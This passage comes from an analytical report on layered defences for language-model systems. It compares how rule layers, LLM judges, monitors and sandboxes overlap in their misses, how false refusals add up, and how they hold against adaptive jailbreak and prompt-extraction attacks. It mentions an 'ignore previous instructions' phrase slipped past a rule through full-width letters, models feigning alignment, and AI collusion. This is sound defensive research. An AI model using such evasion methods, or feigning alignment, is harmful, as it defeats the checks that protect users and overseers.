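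Layers built from language models can also fail together for other reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies language as one, besides the biases that a judge shares with the model it judges. Two classifiers that cannot read Telugu in Latin script will both miss an attack written in it, so miss rates measured in English don't apply to it. A successful attack can also cross the boundary between a quarantined model and the privileged model that acts on its output, in which case the two count as only one layer.

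### Choosing layers that fail differently

In theory, the remedy is to make different inputs difficult for different layers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. The joint failure rate becomes the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, this covariance can be negative, so programs developed by different methods can in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently.

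Suppose half of the bank's leaks are account numbers and half are descriptions in words, such as "the dentist on Mill Lane with twins". A pattern rule misses 1 per cent of the numbers and 20 per cent of the descriptions. A judge misses 20 per cent of the numbers, because it sometimes overlooks one in a long table, but recognises all but 1 per cent of the descriptions. Each misses 10.5 per cent of leaks overall, but only 0.2 per cent get past both, compared with 1.1 per cent if their misses were independent.

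These numbers are invented to show that the effect is possible. Two real detectors may both do badly on the same cases, such as vague descriptions, even if they use different techniques.

### How many layers a combination is worth

Yang proposes a single number for the overlap, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The value n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through as many faults as the real combination. For the two judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or 1.32, whereas it would be 2 if they were independent.

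The lowest possible value of n is ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g), which equals 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. A combination reaches this floor when all the other layers also miss every case that the best layer misses. For layers that miss 5 and 50 per cent, g is 15.8 per cent and the floor is 1.62. A result of 1.62 for these layers would mean that the weaker one adds nothing, even though it is higher than the judges' 1.32. Yang therefore reports the floor next to each result, along with (n − floor) / (number of layers − floor), which is 0 for complete overlap and 1 for independence.

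The measure describes how much the layers overlap, not how safe they are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all faults get a perfect score of 2 but together let through 25 per cent of faults. The two judges score 1.32 but let through only 5.2 per cent, so a bank choosing between the two pairs should prefer the judges.

### How false refusals accumulate

A fault gets through only if every layer misses it, but a sound reply gets through only if no layer objects. If any layer can veto a reply and the layers' false refusals are independent, the share of sound replies they block is

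1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the layers' false-refusal rates. Ten layers that each block 1 per cent of sound replies would together block 9.6 per cent, and ten that each block 5 per cent would block 40 per cent. The data governance book uses the same formula for its input and output filters, whose assumed rates produce 4.9 per cent between them.

Correlation between layers reduces false blocks, because layers that wrongly block the same acceptable replies block fewer in total. The combined false-block rate can be as low as the strictest layer's rate or as high as the sum of all the rates. Two layers that process text in very different ways may therefore catch more faults than two similar ones, but also block more legitimate requests.

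A veto is not the only way to combine detectors. The table applies several rules to the bank's 100,000 monthly replies, 200 of which are faulty. Each detector misses 20 per cent of faults and flags 1 per cent of sound replies, and false alarms are independent:

| Rule for stopping a reply | Faults missed | Sound replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 40 | 998 |
| Either of two, with independent misses | 8 | 1,986 |
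| Either of two, with misses correlated at 0.43 | 22 | 1,986 |
| Both of two, with independent misses | 72 | 10 |
| Two of three, with independent misses | 21 | 30 |

If misses are independent, the second detector with a veto prevents 32 misses but adds 988 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 31 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a correlation of 0.43, it prevents only 18 misses, and a miss must be more than about 54 times as harmful. Adding the second detector is still better than lowering a single detector's threshold until it catches 95 per cent of faults and flags 5 per cent of sound replies, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 133 times as harmful.

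The majority vote improves on a single detector in both columns, but it requires three detectors and depends just as much on their errors being independent. If all three wrongly flag the same acceptable replies and miss the same faults, their vote is no better than one detector's decision.

These formulas also assume that each layer behaves in the assembled system as it did alone. In a seven-layer experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the layers refused 60 per cent of a set of harmless prompts between them when tested separately. The assembled system refused 83 per cent, because some layers changed how the model generated its answers.

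### When the order of execution matters

If every layer reads the same unchanged text and any of them can stop it, their order cannot affect which replies get through. It affects only cost and delay, so the cheap checks should usually come first. Suppose a pattern rule costs 0.01p per message and a judge costs 1p. If the rule stops 60 per cent of messages during a flood of crude attacks, running it first costs an average of 0.41p per message, compared with about 1p if the judge runs first.

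The order of layers changes the result when one layer alters what the next receives. For example, a rule that searches for "ignore previous instructions" can catch the phrase in full-width letters if normalisation runs first. If normalisation runs afterwards, the rule misses the phrase, and the model then receives it in ordinary letters.

Masking can cause the opposite problem. If a program replaces account numbers with placeholders, a later check can't compare the destination of a refund with the customer's account. The bank would have to run the check before masking or give it separate access to the original numbers.

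Order also matters if a case can skip later checks because of one layer's result, as in a cascade. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the same components in a different order are a different system, so the bank should repeat its tests after changing the order.

### Many imperfect layers or a few different ones

The case for using many layers is that no available technique is reliable enough on its own where a failure would be catastrophic. Dung and Mai consider layering, known as defence in depth, better than searching for one perfect solution. They note that Google DeepMind appeals to this approach for the risk of misuse. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and the researcher Neel Nanda sees interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one layer among several.

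This view has some support from software, where Littlewood and colleagues report that every controlled experiment they knew of found multi-version systems more reliable on average than single versions. Even a mediocre layer can be valuable if it fails on different cases from the other layers. If the bank already has a judge that misses 10.5 per cent of faults, adding a similar judge at a correlation of 0.43 lowers the joint miss rate to 5.2 per cent. Adding instead an independent rule that misses 30 per cent lowers it to 3.2 per cent. The rule would remain the better choice until its miss rate reached about 49 per cent.

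The opposing concern is that layers which look different can depend on the same conditions. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods, which are ways of making a model behave as its developers intend:

- **Human feedback** and **AI feedback** reward the model for answers that people or another model prefer.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- **Debate** has two models argue before a human judge.
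- **Representation engineering** changes the model's internal activations.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has people divide hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results.

They then asked which of seven general conditions could make each method fail:

| Condition | Methods that could fail | Unclear |
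|---|---|---|
| Training for good behaviour carries over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |
| The model learns early to pretend that it is aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Later training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
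| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three methods easiest to add to current training, but they share almost all their failure conditions. Using all three may therefore add much less protection than would be expected from three methods. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the first condition in the table clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on methods that fail under different conditions from one another, often in preference to methods that are less likely to fail.

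Their analysis, which they describe as exploratory, is based on judgements rather than measurements. A shared condition shows that two methods could fail together, but not how likely this is. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, although they write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both.

Both arguments allow for several layers, but they differ on how much safety a builder can infer from the number of layers. The sceptics have the stronger case, because multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, and developing them separately doesn't ensure that. Before buying another detector, the bank can test it on faults that its present layers missed, to measure how much protection it would add, and on a sample of sound replies that they passed, to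 measure how many more customers it would turn away.

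## Tests on fixed sets of cases

The most direct way to learn whether two layers miss the same faults is to run both on the same cases and count the faults both miss. Researchers collect and label the cases beforehand and don't change them in response to the results, so they can compare any combination of layers fairly.

### A rule layer and four judges

Yang tested a rule layer and four judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a shell command or changing access to a cloud account. The correct response is to block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The rule layer compares the text of each action with 174 patterns. The judges read each action without its human-written description, which often gave the answer away.

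| Pair | Missed by each layer alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rule layer was less accurate than either judge, but a judge paired with it let through about a quarter as many harmful actions as the two judges did together. All six pairs of judges shared significantly more misses than independent layers would, while none of the four pairs of a judge and the rule layer did. Using judges from different companies barely reduced the overlap. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its misses overlapped with those of the GPT and Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

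These results don't prove that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Yang ran an equivalence test, which is passed only if the data rule out a substantial association; failing to find one is not enough. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rule layer misses an action when the judge also misses it, divided by the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang set the acceptable range at 0.5 to 2. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the plausible values ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the data are compatible with a strong overlap. None of the four pairs passed after a correction for multiple tests, and Yang states that "independence was not established".

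The rule layer's accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. It missed about 6 per cent of the harmful actions in each of two of the test's three collections, but 52.9 per cent (46 of 87) in the third, which covers cloud accounts, databases and software deployment. The 6 per cent figures make the layer look more accurate than it is, because the project team had tuned the rules on one of those collections and fixed gaps found with the other.

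Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky shell scripts that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. The rule layer missed 431, and three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407. The overlap between the rule layer's misses and a judge's was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. The evidence for an advantage from mixing rules and judges is therefore strong for Yang's own cases but weaker elsewhere.

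### How the scoring of escalations changed the results

Each layer could also send an action to a person for review. Yang had no data on what reviewers would decide, and therefore scored the results twice, counting an escalation first as a catch and then as a miss. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers escalated between 2 and 17. The choice of scoring reversed five conclusions, all in ways that affected how good GPT-5.5 looked:

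| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4%, the lowest of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| Correlation between its misses and other judges' misses | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it adds to the catches of the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
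| Multiplication-equivalent layers in a pair with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

The right method depends on the system. If the bank holds a suspicious refund until somebody reviews it, an escalation prevents the loss for the time being. If nobody works at night and the refund goes through after an hour, the same escalation is a miss. Reporting only one of the two figures can make a judge that often defers to people look much more capable than it is.

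### What an extra layer adds

Yang counted the harmful actions that an extra layer caught after three judges had all missed them, whereas builders usually judge a new layer by its accuracy on its own. The totals below add up the results for all four ways of choosing three judges from four, so the same action can count more than once. The miss rates treat an escalation as a miss, so the rule layer's rate is 13.9 per cent here rather than 13.4.

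| Added layer | Miss rate alone | New catches, escalation counts as a catch | New catches, escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 31 | 86 |
| Rule layer with an extra pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 31 | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 21 | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 9 |

The pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the stack as a whole caught no additional harmful actions. Most of the pack's extra catches were in the cloud collection, where all four judges had already caught the same actions. The crude list of 50 patterns missed most harmful actions but stopped a few that three judges had let through.

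This is one pack tested mostly on one subject, and Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. But one counterexample is enough to show that a lower miss rate doesn't guarantee a safer system.

### What switching a layer off measures

The usual way to measure a layer's contribution is an ablation, a test that removes or alters one component and compares the results. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reviewed 19 layered defences against prompt injection. The developers of 16 had removed components or tested them in isolation. None had kept a component in place and held its answer constant, and only one stated clearly what the system did with the cases a missing component would have judged.

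That detail can decide the result. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş experimented on BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that checks a model's tool calls. Its early stages score each prompt and send doubtful ones to a small language model, the arbitrator. If the arbitrator doesn't clear a prompt, or a release rule overrides its clearance, the gateway blocks the prompt. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the arbitrator. The researchers then disabled it in several ways:

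| Change to the arbitrator | Final decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Switched off, with its prompts allowed unless a later check objects | 674 |
| Switched off, with its prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Switched off, with the gateway's own fallback in use | 12 |
| Left on, but always answering "harmless" | 140 |
| Left on, but always answering "malicious" | 12 |

Most of the 674 changed decisions were not due to the arbitrator, although in a conventional ablation all of them would probably be attributed to it. In that version of the test, the arbitrator's 7,453 prompts also bypassed the rule that blocks unresolved cases. A later check blocked 6,767 of them, leaving 686. The complete gateway also let 12 of those through, so 674 decisions changed.

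Fixing the arbitrator's answer while keeping every other rule in force shows how much its judgement affects the results. The complete gateway released 12 of the prompts sent to the arbitrator. Answering "malicious" every time blocked those 12, and answering "harmless" every time released 140 more. The arbitrator's answers could therefore affect at most 152 of the 7,453 prompts.

### Why position can matter more than quality

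All 152 of those prompts were attacks. The release rules blocked every harmless prompt that reached the arbitrator, even if the arbitrator classified it as harmless. A perfect arbitrator could therefore do no better than one that labelled every prompt malicious.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş confirmed this by fixing a software fault that had garbled the arbitrator's input. Before the fix, the arbitrator ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt only 39 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The fix raised this to 86 per cent, but the gateway caught 41 fewer attacks, because the repaired arbitrator labelled prompts harmless more often and the only prompts this label could release were attacks.

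Replacing the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger public classifier, changed 16 final decisions. Prompt Guard 2 correctly cleared 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway still blocked all of them. In an earlier stage, where its scores helped decide which prompts went to the arbitrator, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions. The gateway's catch rate rose from 80.7 to 81.3 per cent, and its false alarms fell from 4.2 to 3.7 per cent.

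A component's position can limit how useful it is even when the release rules are generous, because earlier stages determine the mix of cases it receives. Suppose the bank's filters send 1,000 suspicious messages to a judge, of which 960 are attacks and 40 come from honest customers. Blocking every message is right 960 times. A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time about both groups is right only 950 times, because it clears 38 honest customers but lets through 48 attacks. The judge is worth having only if turning away an honest customer is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as admitting an attack.

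The arbitrator's quality matters much more when the cases are a mix of malicious and benign prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a second cascade from public classifiers, in which 48 per cent of the 3,541 prompts that reached the arbitrator were malicious. The arbitrator, Llama Guard 3, made 519 more correct decisions than always giving the better of the two fixed answers would have. When at least 97 per cent of the prompts were malicious, no arbitrator could have gained more than 80 correct decisions in 3,000.

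An ablation of a cascade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful and harmless cases reached the component, which of them it could release, and what the system did with them when the component was off. Two extra runs in which the component gives fixed answers provide much of this information. If the bank's results barely change when its judge always answers "block", a more expensive judge in the same position won't improve them.

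### Tests that report gains from combined layers

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested three layers on assistants that answer from retrieved documents. A filter looks for suspicious passages, a structured prompt tells the model to treat documents as data, and a final check examines the response. They used 847 attacks, 500 harmless contexts and seven language models:

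| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless contexts wrongly flagged | Ordinary task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and structured prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| All three | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The gain is large. The filter stopped 44 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the structured prompt stopped 43 per cent of those that remained, and the response check stopped 63 per cent of the rest. But the four set-ups add the layers in only one order, so they don't show how well the response check would work alone. If it catches most of the same attacks as the filter, the bank could drop the filter and avoid its false alarms.

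The fall in false alarms is also odd, because adding a layer that can only block should never reduce them. Ramakrishnan and Balaji say the response check lets the system recover from excessive filtering. This implies that a later layer can overrule an earlier one, but they don't describe how, and false alarms had already fallen before they added that check. The tests also used early models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so the baseline of 73.2 per cent is a poor guide to current systems.

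A gain from layers is easier to explain if each layer covers a route that the other misses. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a controlled environment in which regulators could test an AI agent. A monitor compares each tool call with a plan made in advance, but it cannot detect the system calls (requests to the operating system) that a tool makes while running. An operating-system sandbox restricts those calls. On 100 cases of forbidden system calls, the monitor alone prevented 74 per cent, and the monitor and sandbox together prevented all 100.

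The 74 per cent figure probably overstates what the monitor did. It includes every forbidden call that was routed through the monitor and 48 per cent of those made inside a tool. Since the monitor can't inspect calls inside a tool, something else, perhaps ordinary file permissions, must have stopped that 48 per cent. Duddu and colleagues give no result for the sandbox alone, so it is unclear how many of the 100 cases needed the monitor.

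In the reported tests, the monitor and sandbox never blocked a permitted action. However, the tests count an action as permitted only if it follows the plan, so a harmless departure counts as a violation. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often users would meet false refusals. The results for another component, a language model that judges whether a disclosure complies with privacy law, are more informative. It was tested on 75 lawful and 75 unlawful disclosures. Depending on which model ran the agent, the judge wrongly blocked between 4 and 10 per cent of the lawful ones, and with one of the three models it allowed 18 per cent of the unlawful ones.

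The largest of these tests comes from Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*. They combined six benchmarks with 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks, and compared every combination of three kinds of check. Local checks use a language model to inspect what an agent reads and which tools it calls. Role checks use a model to decide whether a message suits the agent's assigned job. Code checks enforce fixed rules on message formats, routes and capabilities. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded was:

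| Checks in place | Attacks passed between agents (ACIArena) | Malicious tool calls (Agent Security Bench) | Hidden puzzles that waste computation (OverThink) | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 27.1% |
| Code checks | 22.3% | 44.7% | 33.4% | 26.4% |
| Role checks | 12.0% | 36.6% | 34.6% | 21.7% |
| Local checks | 23.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Local and role checks | 12.0% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
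| All three | 11.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The local checks and role checks complement each other well. Used alone, local checks leave 29 per cent of the successful attacks and role checks leave 80 per cent. If their effects multiplied, the two together would leave 23 per cent, for an overall success rate of 6.2 per cent. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 5.1 per cent, probably because each works on attacks that the other hardly affects. Role checks halve the attacks passed between agents, and local checks stop the hidden puzzles completely.

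Both kinds of check use a language model, while the code checks, which work differently, added almost nothing. This contrasts with Yang's result, in which a rule layer added far more than another judge. A different technique helps only if it can detect faults the other checks miss. Kachuee and colleagues point out that many attacks in these benchmarks use permitted routes and valid formats, so rules about routes or formats would not detect them.

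The paper reports success on the harmless tasks instead of a false-refusal rate. Success fell from 50.0 to 48.4 per cent, which is within the margin of error. This measure can hide false refusals, because blocking a task doesn't change the score if the agent would have failed it anyway, and the unguarded agent failed half of them. Task success still fell much less than with some single guards. AgentDoG, a model that reviews the agent's whole course of action, let 13.0 per cent of attacks succeed and cut task success to 25.5 per cent.

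The defence also worked with two other agent models, reducing the attack success rate from 30.6 to 4.2 per cent with one and from 30.9 to 8.8 per cent with the other. But an AI coding tool wrote the role descriptions and rules after reading each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases. Although the samples were separate from the test cases, the defence was still prepared for the kinds of attack it would face, which a bank writing its own rules would have to guess.

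### What a fixed test cannot show

A fixed test measures performance on its own cases, and other cases can give very different results. BARBICAN, a gateway with several stages, caught 80.7 per cent of attacks on its own benchmark, where the project's generator had produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested it on 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless texts from independent collections. It caught only 31.2 per cent of those attacks and wrongly flagged 18.0 per cent of the harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2, a single classifier working alone, caught 78.2 per cent and wrongly flagged 16.9 per cent, an advantage over BARBICAN that could not be predicted from the gateway's own benchmark.

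A large number of cases can also make a test seem more thorough than it is. Ramakrishnan and Balaji's 847 attacks are variations on 200 templates, so a filter that recognises one version of an attack may easily recognise the others. Measuring rare joint failures takes many more cases than most tests contain. In one of Yang's collections, the rule layer and a judge never missed the same action in 129 harmful cases. With 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that the joint miss rate is below about 2.3 per cent. For a bank with 200 faulty replies a month, that means between zero and almost five would reach customers.

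Small choices in running the test can affect the results as much as the layers do. When Yang let the DeepSeek judge read the descriptions of the cloud actions, its misses in that collection fell from five to zero, because the descriptions hinted at the answer. Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 6 of the 379 harmless actions in one run and 76 in another, under different test conditions, though the records list the same version for both. In another run, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version of Claude Opus from the one Yang requested. The overlap between judges was more stable than these individual error rates and reappeared each time Yang collected the verdicts again.

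How a test recognises refusals can also determine its result. Maiorano (2026), in *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, tested a Gemini model on 45 harmful prompts and several hundred variations. A program that searched the replies for standard refusal phrases detected no refusals. A language model that read the replies to one group of variations judged that the Gemini model had refused between 56 and 100 per cent of that group, depending on the category. The phrase search had missed many refusals because they used other words.

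Finally, the attacks in a fixed test don't change in response to the defence. Ramakrishnan and Balaji acknowledge that an attacker could develop new attacks to get past their layers, and Yang warns that even two layers with nearly independent errors may offer no protection against somebody who searches for the cases both miss.

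## Tests against attackers who adapt

To measure protection against an adaptive attacker, researchers have to let the attack change during the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards this way, using 100 harmful requests and two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat.

### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Their main attack was an automated search that had full details of the safeguard it faced and tried a median of 720 prompts per request. They ran it three times against each safeguard. A second attack used a language model to rewrite the requests, and tried a median of only 24 prompts. On Vicuna, the results were:

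| Safeguard | Main attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and replies | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Vote between replies to altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
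| Probe near the start of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

The guard model cut the main attack's success rate from 74 to 3 per cent, the vote reduced it a little, and the other five safeguards had no measurable effect on it. A fixed test can mislead. The probe halfway through the model blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 prompts that the search had adapted to it.

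The guard's advantage also depended on the attack. The second attack got past the guard 19 per cent of the time, even though it tried far fewer prompts than the main attack and did worse against every other safeguard. The system prompt had done nothing against the main attack, but it stopped the second attack more often than any other safeguard did. A builder who tested against only the main attack would have seen no reason to keep the system prompt.

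### What it means for layers to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful answer past both layers, using a different prompt for each?
- Do both layers miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attack on the assembled system succeed?

Suppose an attacker asks the bank's assistant for another customer's address. One wording may get past only a pattern rule, and another only a judge. Both layers are then vulnerable to the same request, but neither prompt gets past both. The correlation formula for a joint miss rate applies only if both layers assess the same prompt. Even then, it can't predict the result of an attack on the assembled system, because some layers change what the others receive and the attacker can search for a prompt that gets past all of them.

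When the attacker could tailor a prompt to each layer, the same requests tended to succeed against all of them. Correlations between pairs of layers, excluding the guard, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers measurably exceeded that. Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others to get past Vicuna, the same effect of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

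Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 of the prompts that the searches had produced through every layer to find out whether the layers missed the same ones. The guard blocked 786. The filter for improbable text and the probe near the start of the model blocked none, so their misses had a correlation of 1. Here that meant only that neither layer had done anything, although it would normally suggest a shared flaw. Running the same prompts on the unprotected model shows that these two layers had no effect.

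Finally, they attacked several combinations as complete systems. The prediction in the table is the share of requests on which every layer failed when attacked separately:

| Combination | Predicted success | Success against the best single layer | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
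| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and system prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Unusual-token filter and vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The six layers together did better than the best single layer, but achieved less than half the predicted improvement. No pair of layers did better than its stronger layer alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. Chance in the search probably explains part of it too. Two runs against the unprotected model would each succeed on 74 per cent of requests, but they would both succeed on the same request in only about 67 per cent of cases (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). The same method would predict a seven-point improvement from two layers that do nothing. Either way, the bank can't work out its assistant's resistance from separate tests of its filters.

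Adding the other six layers to the guard barely changed security, since the difference between 3 and 2 per cent is within the margin of error, but it greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. The guard alone refused 26 per cent of harmless requests written to match the harmful ones, while the full stack refused 83 per cent, including 23 of the 100 requests that no layer refused on its own. On a separate collection, the full stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests. Ordinary customers would meet fewer refusals, because both collections consist of requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, but a service with refusal rates anywhere near these would be unusable.

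### How far these results carry over to newer models

Llama-2 has stronger safety training than Vicuna, and even without any safeguard the main attack succeeded on only 15 per cent of requests. None of 300 attempts got past all seven layers. Without the guard, 6.3 per cent succeeded, which was more than the predicted 1.3 per cent and the 5.3 per cent that got past the best single layer. Harmless requests were refused even more often than on Vicuna. Llama-2 refused half of the matched harmless requests by itself and all of them with the seven layers in place.

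Alotaibi and Ahmed don't claim that their results hold for the largest current models or for commercial systems. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI systems at Britain's AI Security Institute, also found that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance, which depends mainly on how much engineering its developer has put into safeguards. The percentages for Vicuna are therefore a poor guide to what the bank would buy. The warning against combining separate measurements is more likely to apply, because the prediction was too optimistic on both models.

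A study of two slightly newer open models points the same way. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared fixed prompts for 300 harmful requests with an attacker model that had up to ten attempts at each. Their layered defence marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the same model review its own reply in a separate conversation. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

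| Defence | Fixed prompts succeeded | Succeeded within ten attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Marking | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Marking, reminder and review | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The layered defence was the strongest in both tests, but it cut successful attacks by 71 per cent on fixed prompts and by only 39 per cent when the attacker could try again. On one of the two models, the fixed test also ranked two of the defences in the wrong order.

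Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies. An attacker that never saw the replies defeated the layered defence on 41 of 100 sampled requests. Limiting the number of attempts should therefore help, and this is easier for a bank, which knows who its customers are, than for a free chatbot.

Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to reduce false refusals by applying the defence only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these requests accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. Because every cascade has this weakness, they applied the final version of the defence to every request.

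### A test of nine defences that favoured the output filter

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker far more attempts. They put three secrets, such as an access code, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off its built-in safety filters. An attacking program, also based on Gemini, sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and revised them according to the replies. Each reply scored 0.30 for every secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each copied passage of at least seven words from the system prompt.

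| Defence | Round in which a reply scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input sanitisation, by rules and a classifier | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All of these defences | Never |
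| All except the output filter | Never (highest score 0.10) |

Only the two configurations with an output filter scored zero leaks. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code has to enforce security, because the model under attack can't be trusted to protect itself.

This result is weak evidence for that conclusion, which may still be right. The filter blocks any reply that contains exact text from the system prompt, and the score counts only exact text. A reply that disclosed a secret in another form would pass the filter and score zero, so the test could hardly record a failure of the filter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that the filter and the score both miss reworded and encoded secrets, yet they describe the filter's record as perfect.

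The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It describes six runs of 5,000 attacks on the two configurations with a filter, or 30,000 attacks, but reports a total of 15,000. It also states that the attacker achieved "complete disclosure across all nine configurations tested", which contradicts its main finding. Most of its authors work at Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends keeping sensitive systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified them.

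The configuration without an output filter is more informative, because the scoring could detect its failures. Each of its defences had broken within 277 rounds when used alone. Together they allowed 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks, and no reply contained a complete secret word for word. This is some of the better evidence for layering against an adaptive attacker, but it comes from one run, and the scoring would again have missed secrets disclosed in other forms.

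The test also shows that a short trial can be misleading. The highest score against the rules placed before and after the other instructions was 0.05 after 25 rounds, but it had reached 0.95 by round 277. Deep and colleagues add that developers should keep secrets out of prompts wherever possible. For the bank, this design measure works against any number of attempts, because the assistant can't disclose a password it never receives.

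### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tested them mainly with human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution", and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both are added to a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests.

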